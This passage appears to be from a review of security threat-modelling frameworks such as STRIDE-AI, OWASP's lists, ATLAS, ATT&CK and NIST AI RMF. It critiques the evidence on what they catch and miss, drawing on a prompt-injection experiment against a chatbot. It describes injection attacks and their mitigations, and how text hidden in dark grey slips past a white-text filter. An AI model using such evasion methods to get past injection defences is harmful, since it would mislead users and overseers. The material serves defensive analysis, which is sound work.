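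The researchers wrote 50 attack prompts, ten for each of five types of attack, and ran each prompt three times, for 150 interactions. Two reviewers judged the results. An attack succeeded if the model left its assigned subject, revealed its developer's instructions or produced prohibited content. All three criteria concern what the model wrote, so the success rate doesn't measure how often an attacker would have obtained real data.

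Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz stripped markup from retrieved documents and enclosed retrieved text in tags that marked it as a user's email. After these two changes, the attacks' success rate fell from 80% to 15%, and the risk score fell from 20 out of 25 (critical) to 10 (medium).

The baseline of 80% is for the same chatbot without the two controls. No second team secured the chatbot without STRIDE-AI, or with ordinary STRIDE, so the experiment measures the effect of the controls and not of the framework. At most, STRIDE-AI led the assessors to choose those controls. That contribution was probably small, because someone who had never heard of STRIDE could have found both in standard advice against prompt injection. Microsoft's guidance recommends marking untrusted data explicitly, and Reddy and Gujral had proposed both tags and the filtering of incoming text the year before.

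The two controls, as described, don't explain why direct jailbreaks, in which the attacker types the attack straight into the chat, fell from 70% to 10%. Both controls act on retrieved text, which a direct jailbreak doesn't use. Perhaps the revised instructions to the model contained more than the tags. Some of the percentages also can't be exact, because each type of attack had 30 runs and 85% of 30 is 25.5. Rounding to the nearest 5% would account for this, but the paper doesn't mention rounding.

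Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that a single sandbox case is a narrow basis for conclusions, and that their risk scores depend heavily on the analyst's judgement. They do not report trying to rewrite the attacks to get around the new controls, as a real attacker would. To find out what the framework itself contributes, researchers would need to give several teams the same chatbot and the same number of hours, let only half of them use STRIDE-AI, and then have the same attackers test every team's result.

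## Why do recognised frameworks persuade sceptical reviewers?

The company's security board must decide whether the email assistant can go live. Its members didn't design the assistant, and they may have an hour to read an assessment that took an analyst two weeks to write. They know that the analyst reports to the manager who wants to launch the assistant. If the analyst writes only that the risk is acceptable, the board has little basis for judging that claim except the analyst's reputation.

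A table with a reasoned answer to each of OWASP's ten LLM risks looks convincing to sceptical reviewers, and there are five main arguments for trusting it. First, other people wrote the list, so the analyst couldn't leave out awkward threats. Second, the board already knows the terms. Third, a reader can trace each control to a threat. Fourth, the board can compare the AI assistant with other systems. Fifth, if something goes wrong, the company can show that it followed accepted practice.

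There is little direct evidence that such tables change reviewers' decisions. Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, suggests that teams look into ATLAS because, in its experience, teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks, but it gives no figures. OWASP counted more than 10,000 downloads of its 2026 list in the first 48 hours, which shows demand for the list but not how people used it. A direct test would give reviewers a sound assessment and a flawed one, each with and without a table, and compare how often they accepted each version. If the table raised acceptance of both assessments equally, it would be persuading reviewers without helping them tell sound from flawed. Without such evidence, the case for trusting the tables depends mostly on the arguments for them.

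### Other people wrote the list

An analyst who chooses which threats to assess can pick only those that already have controls. If the assistant requires a login, encrypts its connections and scans attachments, the analyst could list password guessing, eavesdropping and viruses, and show a control for each. OWASP's list makes this harder because the analyst has to write something under "excessive agency", even if the answer is awkward. The board also knows that nobody drew up the list to suit this assistant.

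But the analyst still chooses the list. The assistant has a long-term memory, so Memory & Context Poisoning, an entry on OWASP's agent list, is an obvious risk to check. An analyst who uses only the LLM list never has to address that entry, and a board that sees all ten rows filled in may not think to ask about a second list. The analyst also draws the diagram and may miss threats to anything left out of it, as the EchoLeak case showed with the user's screen.

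The analyst also decides what counts as an answer. One analyst could fill the prompt injection row by describing the two-model design, and another by writing that the model has instructions to ignore commands in emails.

A board can prevent much of this by choosing the framework itself before the analyst starts and requiring each row to include a test result.

The people who write the lists may have a commercial interest in them. OWASP names F5 and WitnessAI among its sponsors and Palo Alto Networks among the contributors to the list, and the list's founder, Steve Wilson, is chief AI and product officer at Exabeam. All four companies sell security products and would gain if customers worried more about the risks those products address. This gives them a motive to distort the ranking, but it isn't evidence that anyone did. The 2026 edition also used thousands of incident records, which made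 distortion harder. Michael Bargury of Zenity, another security company, says it was the first edition to weigh the experts' ranking against such records, and that the two agreed most clearly on excessive agency. The board has more reason to worry that the designer wants a favourable result, and an outside list protects against that.

### Terms the board already knows

A board member who has read twenty assessments with OWASP's headings can find the row on excessive agency in seconds and knows to check which tools the assistant has, which permissions they carry, and what it can do without approval. An analyst's own scheme would take longer to read, and a missing topic would be harder to notice.

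Thoughtworks argues that without a shared vocabulary, security can turn into a "checkbox exercise". Critics say frameworks can have the same effect, and both could be right. A reviewer who understands the heading "excessive agency" can use it to ask good questions, but one who doesn't may only check that the row is filled in.

A framework's vocabulary also helps only the people who know it. The board may know OWASP's terms while its auditor works from ISO/IEC 42001 and its lawyer from the EU's AI Act. Crosswalks are meant to solve this. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* matches 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks. An analyst with a finding classed as excessive agency can look for the corresponding item in the auditor's framework, and the auditor can check it without learning OWASP's terms. OWASP also suggests using the crosswalk to look for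 gaps in coverage.

But the 25 frameworks differ in kind. ATLAS describes attacks, while the AI Act imposes legal duties, so a match to one doesn't mean the same as a match to the other. Dhiman objects that crosswalks make unlike frameworks look interchangeable, and warns that a mapping can fail without anyone noticing. For example, a crosswalk might match the assistant's log of tool requests to the AI Act's logging duty for high-risk systems. That duty doesn't apply if the assistant isn't high-risk, and if it is, the company also has to meet requirements on risk management, human oversight, accuracy and much else. Either way, the lawyer can't tell from the match whether the assistant complies.

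A language model can now also produce a complete mapping in minutes, with a plausible reason for every match, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Validating LLM Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*. The Alliance, an industry body, publishes a matrix of 243 control objectives for AI. It notes that no authoritative mapping from this matrix to NIST's framework exists, so nobody can look up the right answers.

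Checking a mapping is much slower. Fifty-one vulnerabilities and 25 frameworks make 1,275 pairs, and a reviewer who spent five minutes on each would need about 106 hours. Each new framework adds another 51 pairs. Pkg Stats' *GenAI Security Crosswalk* lists an earlier release that covered 17 frameworks. The eight added since then account for 408 of the pairs, but adding them to the mapping did not make any system safer.

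But a reviewer doesn't have to check every match. If one match in ten is wrong, a random sample of twenty will include at least one error about 88% of the time. At five minutes per match, checking the sample takes less than two hours. The reviewer has to choose the sample, because an analyst would naturally offer the matches that work best.

### Tracing each control to a threat

With a good table, the board can look up a threat, such as the mail tool sending secrets to an outside address, and see which controls are supposed to stop it. The board can also look up a control to see why it is there, which remains useful long after the launch. If users complain about having to confirm each new recipient with a click, an engineer who wants to remove that step can check which threat would return.

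The link records somebody's belief that the control bears on the threat, but not how well the control works or whether it covers every route. The confirmation click, for example, covers one way of getting secrets out but does nothing about stolen text in a web address. In the STRIDE-AI experiment, attacks on the chatbot still succeeded 15% of the time after the researchers added their two controls. A table linking those controls to prompt injection would look the same if the rate were 1% or 60%.

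So the board needs a test result beside each link that matters. Tracing tells it which tests to ask for.

### Comparing one system with another

Suppose the board has to choose between two suppliers of email assistants, and both send a table with all ten OWASP rows filled. The first supplier spent months splitting its assistant into a reader and a sender, which made the product less convenient. The second added a sentence to the model's instructions and spent an afternoon on the table. They tie on the number of rows filled, so if the board then decides on price and convenience, the second supplier wins, and the first concludes that the redesign wasn't worth the money.

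Shared headings make the two tables easier to read side by side, but a comparison also needs a shared measure. Saparning (2026) similarly complains in *AI Deployment Authorisation* that the results of AI audits are hard to compare because auditors use different methods. NIST's AI RMF doesn't supply a measure, since it sets no thresholds. Saparning argues that a company could follow it fully and still not know whether its system was safe enough for a hospital.

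Saparning's own proposal shows that an explicit formula isn't necessarily a sensible one. It scores a system from 0 to 100 on each of five dimensions: risk, alignment, externality (harm to third parties), control and auditability. A regulator would approve the system only if every score reached a set threshold. But Saparning defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm, so the rule, taken literally, would reject a system whose risk was too low. A high score is presumably meant to indicate low risk, but the definition doesn't say so.

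### Rules built on ATLAS, and what the proofs cover

In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, three researchers at the University of Southampton try to make both tracing and comparison more exact. They replace the assessor's overall judgement with fixed rules and use a program to prove that the rules behave properly. The method has three steps:

1. An assessor reads a project's files and scores each control from 0 to 3. For limits on how often someone may query the system, 0 means no limit, 1 a fixed limit, 2 a limit for each customer and 3 a limit that adapts.
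2. Software combines the controls into the mitigations that ATLAS lists. Some controls are mandatory for a mitigation, and others can substitute for one another. The mitigation's strength is the lower of two numbers, the weakest mandatory control and the strongest substitute.
3. Software then rates how feasible each ATLAS technique is, again from 0 to 3. Some mitigations are core for a technique and some are optional. If any core mitigation has strength 0, the technique gets a 3, the worst rating. It gets a 0 only if every core mitigation has strength 3 and every optional one at least 2.

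Suppose a core mitigation has two mandatory controls, which score 3 and 1, and two substitutes, which score 0 and 2. Its strength is the lower of the weakest mandatory score and the best substitute score, min(1, 2) = 1, so the technique it should prevent can be rated no better than 2. A reviewer who doubts the rating can trace it to the control that scored 1, and from there to the file.

The researchers proved four properties of steps 2 and 3. First, every result stays on the scale from 0 to 3. Second, every possible set of scores produces a rating for every technique in the evaluation. Third, when several rules could apply, the software uses the one with the worst rating. Fourth, strengthening a control never makes a technique look more feasible. They ran 302 searches for a counterexample to these properties, covering 32 mitigations and 54 techniques, and found none. The searches covered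 every possible combination of scores, so they provide much stronger evidence than testing a few thousand examples. A check like the fourth would also expose the problem in Saparning's formula.

The proofs don't cover step 1. Two assessors independently scored 15 controls on each of two open-source projects, KServe and vLLM, and gave the same score in 18 of the 30 cases. All but one of the disagreements were by a single level, and the researchers think such differences are unlikely to dominate the results. But in seven of the twelve, one assessor gave a 0 and the other didn't. A single 0 can be enough to put a technique in the worst category, so these small differences may matter quite a lot.

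The proofs also can't show that the researchers linked the right controls to the right mitigations. To test how much the links matter, the researchers tried two other versions and gave each project an overall score, with 324 the worst possible. KServe scored 198 with the original links and 192 with a lenient version, in which any one control could stand in for the others. With a strict version, in which every control was mandatory, all five projects scored 324, even after the researchers raised up to eight controls in each to the top score. All three versions would pass the four checks, because taking a minimum or a maximum keeps a result on the scale and never lowers it when a control improves. Choosing between them therefore still requires a judgement about what counts as "addressed".

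The researchers did not attack any of the systems. The only evidence allowed for controls on who may use a system was the project's introductory file, security policy and documentation, so a project could earn points for describing a control it had implemented badly. The researchers also added two real controls, an inventory of software components and an automated security scan, to copies of KServe and vLLM. In each project, one technique out of 54 moved to the best rating. This shows that the ratings respond to changes in the files, but not that the systems became harder to attack.

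The 54 techniques are also a selection. The full method has 62 controls, but public code gives evidence of only 15, and the researchers left out every technique whose mitigations they couldn't link to at least one of those 15. That rule would also exclude any technique for which ATLAS lists no mitigation, even though a reviewer might want to know about those techniques first.

The researchers acknowledge most of these limits. They write that their ratings aren't probabilities, and that the links between controls and mitigations are policy choices. Reviewers can still use the ratings to locate a disagreement. Instead of arguing about whether a system is secure, they can open the file and examine whether a particular control deserves a 0 or a 1. This is useful even if the final rating is weak evidence about real attacks.

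### Due care, certificates and the law

Reviewers also prefer a recognised framework because it protects them from blame. If the assistant leaks a client's files, a board member can more easily defend having relied on OWASP and NIST than having trusted an analyst's private method, even if the private method was better. This part of the framework's appeal isn't evidence that it protects the client.

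Following accepted practice is still some evidence of care, and institutions treat it that way. Dhiman reports that suppliers are increasingly expected to use the voluntary NIST AI RMF, both by US agencies and in procurement. Colorado's original AI Act, SB 24-205, recognised the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for an affirmative defence, which can succeed even when the accusation is true. The firm also had to have discovered and corrected the violation. Colorado repealed and replaced the statute in 2026. A company that had adopted the AI RMF for that defence then had to find out what legal protection its work gave under the new law, although neither its controls nor the framework had changed.

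Courts have long been wary of treating common practice as proof of care. In the American case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their coal barges in a storm they could have avoided with working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. The court found the tugs unseaworthy anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. The same reasoning could apply to a company that followed a list exactly but ignored a well-known attack not yet on it.

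Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 is stronger evidence than a table the company fills in itself, because an outsider has examined the company's work. The certificate covers the company's processes, not a particular system, although Dhiman notes that the standard requires an impact assessment for systems that could seriously affect people. The standard also leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contract or law, so two companies could both stay certified even if one let an assistant send mail to strangers and the other didn't. Dhiman also warns that a voluntary certificate can't replace legal conformity under the EU's AI Act.

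A customer who receives such a certificate can reasonably conclude that somebody at the company is responsible for AI risk and that an auditor has checked the process. To learn about the email assistant, the customer has to ask for its impact assessment and test results.

### ATT&CK in Anthropic's safety policy

Frontier developers also cite security frameworks when they explain how they will protect their most capable models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out the safeguards the company intends to apply as its models become more powerful. Version 2.2, in force from May 2025, included a security standard, ASL-3, meant to prevent the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Under threat modelling, the company was to follow "risk governance best practices, such as use of the MITRE ATT&CK Framework". ATT&CK was an example of good practice, so Anthropic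 could use something else.

Under the same standard, the company was to "align to and, as needed, extend" industry frameworks such as ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST 800-53. The standard gave disclosure of sensitive information, tampering and unauthorised elevation of privilege as examples of risks, which are three of STRIDE's six categories, though the policy didn't mention STRIDE. Anthropic's plans of October 2024 had already referred to other frameworks, including ISO 27001, a general standard for managing information security.

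ATT&CK catalogues observed behaviour, so it is a sensible guide to attackers who mostly repeat what others have done. It suited version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, whose standard covered criminal groups, corporate spies and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. The standard excluded state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, for example with novel chains of attack, and ATT&CK is a poor guide to attackers who invent methods. The policy stated this exclusion a few lines before it named ATT&CK, so a reader who saw only the name would miss it. Anthropic also expected independent experts to validate the threat model and attack the defences, so the framework was only part of the evidence.

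The policy required much more for ruling out dangerous capabilities. Anthropic had to make a compelling case that no threat model it had left unevaluated posed a substantial risk. That is close to a claim of completeness, and the policy specified no framework that could establish it.

Version 2.2 is no longer in force. Anthropic describes version 3.0, of February 2026, as a comprehensive rewrite. The current text, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July and is built around industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance. The ASL-3 security standard no longer has its own section, though an appendix contains notes on the ASL levels. The policy may still mention ATT&CK elsewhere, but anyone who quotes the 2025 sentence should cite it as version 2.2 and not present it as a current commitment.

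In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi thinks the rewritten policy depends on flexibility and strong arguments, and therefore on trust in the company. He notes that the policy's security recommendations refer to SL4, a level defined by the research institute RAND. RAND bases each level on how capable an attacker the defences must withstand, so a company can't reach one just by filling in a table of techniques.

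Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes the numbered claim "Threat modeling is sufficient" in its argument about misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Reviewers have to judge the argument for that claim, because they can't check the claim by counting the rows of any framework.

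## How much do analysts and tools miss when they follow a framework?

Most of the evidence comes from conventional security, where researchers have studied frameworks longest. The main studies date from 2015 to 2024, and none involved an AI system. Their percentages may not hold for the email assistant, but an analyst or a tool could easily make the same mistakes when assessing it.

To count what an analyst missed, a researcher needs an answer key. Let C be the number of threats the analyst reported correctly, X the number reported wrongly, and M the number in the key that the analyst missed. Then

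precision = C / (C + X) and recall = C / (C + M).

An analyst who reports 20 threats, 16 of them real, has a precision of 80%. If the key contains 40 threats, the same analyst has a recall of 40%. A real threat that isn't in the key has no effect on recall, so high recall means little if the key is incomplete.

### Fifty-seven students and a newspaper

Analysts had used STRIDE for more than a decade before Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen measured how well it worked, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (2015). They observed 57 final-year master's students in computer science over three years of the same course. The students worked in teams of three to five on a newspaper publisher's digital publishing system. They had three lectures of two and a half hours each, four hours in a supervised lab and about ten days to finish at home. Most practitioners at Microsoft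 reportedly had at most two hours of training in threat modelling.

Each team drew a data-flow diagram and worked out which STRIDE categories applied to each element. The students then used twelve "threat trees" from a Microsoft book, which gave them a much more detailed list than STRIDE's six categories. A threat tree divides a category into increasingly specific threats. For example, one branch of tampering with a data flow ends with an attacker who intercepts and alters messages between two parts of the system.

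In the first two years, the average team reported 21 correct threats and 5 wrong ones, and missed 39. On average, 81% of the threats a team reported were correct (precision), and teams found 36% of the threats in the key (recall). In the third year, four teams analysed a version of the system that already had login and permission controls, and did slightly worse, with 76% precision and 31% recall.

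The teams' results varied widely. One team found 53 of the 55 threats in its answer key, though it also reported 15 wrong ones, more than any other team. Another found 8 of 60, and half of the first ten teams found a quarter or less of the threats in theirs. The researchers found no link between the hours a team spent and the number of correct threats it found.

The researchers looked for threats that everybody forgot and found none. They had the impression that the number of threats overwhelmed the teams. The trees for denial of service had 20 leaves, for example, and the teams missed almost three times as many threats in that category as they found. About half the repudiation threats they reported were wrong, often because the team's description was too vague to amount to a possible attack.

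The students mostly didn't notice how much they had missed. They rated the steps of the method as easy or of normal difficulty, and in discussions at the final exam they still seemed unaware of the gaps. Teams that rated finding threats as harder tended to find more of them. A reviewer who asked the teams how confident they were would have learned little or trusted the wrong teams.

Two of the researchers took the answer key from the same threat trees that the students were using. They marked generously in one respect, because a team that gave one example of eavesdropping got credit for eavesdropping on every connection. If they had counted every element separately, the average key would have had 214 threats. But they accepted a threat as correct only if it clearly matched a leaf of a tree. A real threat that was missing from the trees would therefore have counted as an error if a team reported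 it, and would not have counted as missed if no team did. For example, an analyst who thought of instructions hidden in an email years before anyone wrote a tree for them could have lost marks.

So the 36% measures only how much of the trees the teams covered, and they could have found an even smaller share of all real threats.

The study included no professionals, who might do better than students. A professional might also skip a leaf on purpose because the threat hardly matters to a newspaper, and this marking scheme would count that as a miss. Even so, the result is a good reason not to assume that analysts considered every threat on their list.

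### Would they have done better without a list?

A team that finds 36% of the threats with a list might find only 10% without one, in which case even an imperfect list would be well worth using. In *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, Shostack (2008) presents the element-by-element method as practical for people who aren't security experts, and reports that Microsoft's threat modelling had been effective at finding flaws in product designs. Shostack's judgement came after years of seeing the method used, but Scandariato and colleagues note that Microsoft had never published figures on STRIDE's effectiveness.

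Their own third year provides a small test, in which the four teams wrote security requirements for the newspaper system before and after the STRIDE analysis. In the first version, every team neglected authentication (checking who somebody is), although the task explicitly asked for it. They wrote rules about what "customers" could do without saying how the system would verify that someone was a customer. They also left out the deletion of articles and assumed that no attacker would exploit a faulty feature to get around the rules.

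After using STRIDE, the teams asked for passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire and monitoring of suspicious logins. They also considered for the first time that a fake newspaper site might deceive subscribers. Their requirements became more accurate, but some were too closely tied to the diagram, with rules about data stores that should have been about information.

This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence for STRIDE. The same people worked on the same system both times, so they may have improved because they knew it better. Nobody repeated the exercise without STRIDE for comparison. The teams also had help on the first attempt, because they used another published method for writing security requirements. Scandariato and colleagues call their observations preliminary and ask for a controlled experiment.

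The other experiments they review compare one method with another. In one, 63 students used either attack trees, which break an attacker's goal into steps, or misuse cases, which describe how someone could abuse a feature. Attack trees seemed to produce more threats, but the experimenters didn't check whether the threats were correct. In another, seven professionals tried two libraries of ready-made threats, one organised by STRIDE category, and found about the same number and types of threat with each. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compares two versions of STRIDE. None of these experiments included a group working without a method, so the comparison with unaided judgement remains largely untested.

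A list very probably helps with the threats it contains. Working through it may also use up time that the analyst would have spent on other threats, though this is less certain. The newspaper teams took an average of 33 minutes to find each correct threat, not counting the time to write it up. An analyst who spends a week on the trees has a week less for trying to break into the system.

Language models could reduce this work, because a model can go through 20 leaves for every data flow in minutes. But testing a model as a threat modeller also requires an answer key, and automatically generated labels like ASTRIDE's would omit any threat the labelling software missed.

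### Three products and 191 techniques

Companies install endpoint detection products on their computers to watch for signs of a break-in. These products rely mostly on rules. For example, one rule for the product Carbon Black raises an alert when somebody uses a Windows utility to clear the computer's logs, unless the command matches one of two known harmless uses. Its label is the ATT&CK technique Indicator Removal. A product's ATT&CK coverage is the share of ATT&CK techniques that appear as a label on at least one of its rules.

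Vendors advertise these percentages, and buyers use them. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, University of Illinois, 2024) reports that at least 19 companies had used ATT&CK in their marketing. It also cites a 2020 survey in which 57% of security professionals said they used ATT&CK to judge how well their security products worked.

To see what the percentages mean, the researchers collected the rules of three commercial products in October 2022. They used version 11 of ATT&CK, which had 191 enterprise techniques.

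| Product | Labelled rules | Techniques with at least one rule | Coverage | Coverage by high-risk rules alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 | 55% | No risk scores |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 | 52% | 25% |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 | 48% | 26% |

The last column leaves out all rules that the vendor rated low or medium risk. Analysts tend to look at alerts from those rules last, and may switch off the rules that cause too many false alarms. Splunk could therefore accurately report its coverage as either 52% or 25%, depending on whether it counts the low- and medium-risk rules. Carbon Black rates the severity of an attack but not its overall risk, and its high-severity rules still covered 46% of techniques.

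A technique also counts the same in these percentages whether it has one rule or a hundred. Carbon Black had 142 rules for a single technique, in which an attacker runs malicious code through a trusted Windows program. In each product, between 10% and 13% of the techniques had only one rule.

A company that bought all three products would still have had no rule for 53 of the 191 techniques. Three researchers read MITRE's descriptions of the 53 and concluded that many are difficult or impossible to detect from a computer on the company's network. Eight involve places the company doesn't control, as when an attacker studies its staff on social media. For 21, the suggested detection methods don't work well, and MITRE acknowledges this for 14 of them. A vendor could raise its coverage by writing rules for these techniques anyway, but its customers would mostly get more false alarms.

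Sigma, a collection of rules that anyone can contribute to, had 79% coverage. Its rules may not go through the same quality checks as the commercial ones, but a buyer who compared only coverage would choose it.

### Thirty-seven threats with different labels

Coverage figures are comparable only if vendors label the same attack in the same way. To test whether they do, Virkud and colleagues searched the rule descriptions for named threats, such as malware, known software flaws and groups of attackers. They found 37 threats that appeared in the descriptions for at least two of the three products, and compared the ATT&CK labels on the rules for each threat.

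The vendors rarely gave the same threat the same labels. For 19 of the 37 threats, no two products had any label in common, and the labels matched completely for only one threat. FIN7, a group of attackers, was one of nine threats that appeared in all three products. The rules for FIN7 had 14 different technique labels, and none of these appeared in more than one product.

Some of this is harmless, because a group like FIN7 does many things during a break-in, and one vendor may have written rules for the first step and another for the last. But the researchers also found rules that detect almost the same event and have different labels. Elastic and Splunk each have a rule for suspicious uses of nslookup, a small program that looks up internet addresses. The two rules are the same except that Splunk's includes one extra option of the program. Elastic labels the behavior as a way for attackers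 to control a computer from outside, while Splunk labels it as a way to steal data.

Both labels are reasonable, since an attacker could use nslookup for either purpose. But an analyst investigating a break-in might reach a different conclusion about the attacker's goal depending on which product the company had bought. Also, if these were the only rules for their techniques, a company that bought both products would count two techniques as covered, although it could detect only one kind of event.

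Virkud and colleagues discussed their results with MITRE, where one staff member argued that the variety might be a good thing. The researchers accept that it is unlikely to confuse experienced professionals who use ATT&CK to explain an attack, but they object to using the same labels as a score. A company that assesses cyber risk told them that its customers took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure", and in their conference slides the researchers warn against misreading 99% coverage in the same way.

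### How one rule covers a technique

An intruder who has taken over a computer often tries to find out how it connects to the rest of the network. ATT&CK lists this technique as System Network Configuration Discovery. One way is to run ipconfig, a standard Windows program that displays the network settings.

Suppose a company writes a rule that detects ipconfig. The company can then colour the technique green on its ATT&CK chart. But Strom and colleagues point out that an intruder can get the same network settings with a command in PowerShell, another standard Windows tool. If there were five ways to get the settings and the rule detected one, it would cover only 20% of them, but the chart would look the same as if the rule detected all five.

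Coverage is hard to define even for a single command such as ipconfig. Technicians routinely run it to fix connections, so an alert for each use would give analysts too many false alarms. Strom and colleagues suggest that recording each use for reference after a break-in may be enough. If one company counted that record as coverage and another required an alert, they would get different coverage percentages for identical computers.

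Attackers can also evade a detection rule by changing a detail it depends on. *Getting Started with ATT&CK* (Pennington, Applebaum and colleagues, 2021) describes a rule that looks for mimikatz.exe, a program for stealing passwords. A tester renames the file mimidogz.exe, and the rule no longer detects it. The defenders then look for the way the program reads the computer's memory, and the tester alters that too. Pennington and colleagues recommend repeating this exchange because it shows how well a rule stands up to someone trying to avoid it.

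The same thing could happen with the email assistant. The company could install a filter that removes white text on a white background, then mark the ATLAS entry for indirect prompt injection as covered. But a stranger who put the same instructions in dark grey text, or in a shared document, would get past the filter.

### MITRE's warnings, and its attempt to measure depth

MITRE has long advised against treating ATT&CK as a checklist. In the 2020 revision of their paper, Strom and colleagues call covering every technique "unrealistic". They say the same about covering every way to carry out a single technique, because nobody can know all the ways in advance. They expect anyone who claims coverage to be able to explain which ways they cover. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Published Projects* page describes defending against all the techniques as impractical, and offers a calculator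 that helps an organisation choose ten to start with. In a post titled *The MITRE ATT&CK Framework Is Not A Bingo Card*, the research company Forrester says that a single action is almost never enough to show that a program is malicious.

MITRE's advice to beginners is less strict. Pennington and colleagues tell small teams to take one technique and ask whether they can detect it, rather than attempt a full chart. That is a sensible way to begin, but it produces the yes-or-no scores that cause trouble when somebody adds them up. The guide advises more experienced teams to record low, some or high confidence instead, and to combine several tools by keeping the highest score for each technique. So if one tool reliably detected ipconfig and no tool detected the PowerShell command, a careless team could still rate the technique "high".

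The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has since tried to measure how good a detection is, in a project called Summiting the Pyramid. According to the project's *Changelog*, the first version appeared in September 2023. Version 2.0, in December 2024, added a definition of "robustness" and a way to quantify it, and version 3.0, in May 2025, dealt with ambiguous techniques.

In September 2026 the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) introduced two further measures, implementation coverage and detection quality. They are meant to help assess what an ATT&CK label doesn't show, such as whether a rule detects every meaningful way of carrying out a technique and how easily an attacker could evade it. The Center also applied the approach to 144 Sigma rules for Windows security logs. Its summary of that work, *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test*, concludes that ATT&CK labels alone don't reveal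 the depth or quality of detection.

A company that adopted these measures would have a much better idea of how well its ipconfig rule works. But someone has to list all five ways before the company can say the rule detects four of them, and Strom and colleagues' objection applies to that list too. If an attacker finds a sixth way that the rule misses, the true figure falls to 67%, but the company will still report 80% until someone notices the new method.

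### Problems that survive perfect compliance

Some frameworks are compulsory, and auditors check whether organisations follow them. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) examined three such standards from the United States, which protect federal tax records, credit card payments and the electric grid. They read each standard line by line and recorded every requirement that could leave an organisation insecure even if it did exactly what the text said.

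The researchers recorded 148 problems. Four outside experts then assessed 49 of them, confirming 36 from their own experience, judging that 10 could plausibly occur elsewhere and rejecting 3. It wouldn't be safe to apply this 73% confirmation rate to all 148, because the researchers deliberately gave the experts a larger share of the serious problems. For the tax standard, the experts saw 12 of the 15 problems in the two highest risk classes and only 8 of the other 66.

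Many of the problems are missing instructions. The tax standard, Publication 1075 of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), gives technicians steps for restoring a system from a backup after an attack, but none for checking the backup first, so they could follow every step and reinstall the attacker's way in. It also requires a list of the devices on the network, but doesn't require comparing it with the devices that should be there, so an attacker's machine could end up on the official list.

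Other requirements are vague. Access rules need a review after any "significant change", but the standard doesn't define that term or specify who must do the review. Stevens and colleagues point out that a recruiter with no security training would qualify.

A few requirements do harm. Publication 1075 required organisations to change passwords regularly, which encourages people to write the new ones down near their desks. An organisation unaware of the standard might have made a better choice.

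NIST and others insist that such documents were never meant to serve as checklists, but all four experts had seen auditors use them that way. Audits also take a lot of staff time. At New York City Cyber Command, which protects the city's computer systems, the compliance team and several technicians spent about four months preparing for one tax-data audit. A certificate may also go out of date quickly. Auditors certified the retailer Target as compliant with the credit card standard in September 2013, and that November the company suffered a huge data breach. A company can therefore pass an audit and still be badly exposed, though one case can't show how often this happens.

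Organisations that follow the standards may well be safer than those that don't, but Stevens and colleagues didn't compare the two. They counted the problems that remain when an organisation complies, and only those they could spot by reading the standards. They also judged each standard alone, though a real organisation usually has other rules and habits.

The two experts from New York City Cyber Command rejected the complaint that the tax standard, Publication 1075, fails to protect the names of a taxpayer's spouse and children, because the city encrypts whole tax records, including the names. They also cited a board that reviews every request to install software and an automatic system that raises an alert when a new device joins the network. These measures go beyond what Publication 1075 requires, so an auditor following it line by line would have nowhere to record them.

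## Which AI threats do the frameworks leave out, and how is that measured?

An analyst who answered every item in a framework perfectly could still miss a threat that the framework leaves out. Several research groups have tried to measure how much is missing. Some look for faults in a framework's text, some score it against a list of threats, and some compare it with another framework. Each method can produce a percentage, but the percentages measure different things.

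### What "69.23% unaddressed" means

The most alarming figure is in *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025), which reports that the NIST AI RMF leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed. The paper did not get this figure by listing AI risks and counting how many the framework addresses.

Five researchers read three documents line by line, using a method that Stevens and colleagues had developed for ordinary compliance standards. The documents were NIST's AI RMF, a toolkit on AI and data protection from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and ALTAI, the EU's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. The researchers recorded a "concern" wherever an organisation could weaken its security by doing what the text recommended, so they were counting faults in the instructions rather than attacks missing from a list. They found 136 concerns,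 78 of them in the NIST framework. For example, NIST uses the phrase "acceptable limits" without defining it, and doesn't explain clearly how to retire a system that came from a third party.

The researchers then rated each concern for probability, from 1 to 5, and severity, from 1 to 4, and combined the two ratings into four levels of risk. Their "compliance-security gap" is

gap = (concerns rated high or extremely high ÷ all concerns) × 100.

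A concern counts as "unaddressed" if it is serious, so the gap is the share of concerns that are serious. A framework with one concern, rated high, would have a gap of 100%, while one with 1,000 concerns, half of them rated high, would have a gap of 50%.

The published gaps also don't match the paper's own counts.

| Framework | Concerns | Rated high or extremely high | Share | Published gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
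| NIST AI RMF | 78 | 49 | 63% | 69.23% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63% | 80.00% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 61% | 75.00% |

By these counts the three frameworks are nearly tied, although the paper describes the ICO toolkit as the worst. The paper's discussion gives a third figure for NIST, 56.41%.

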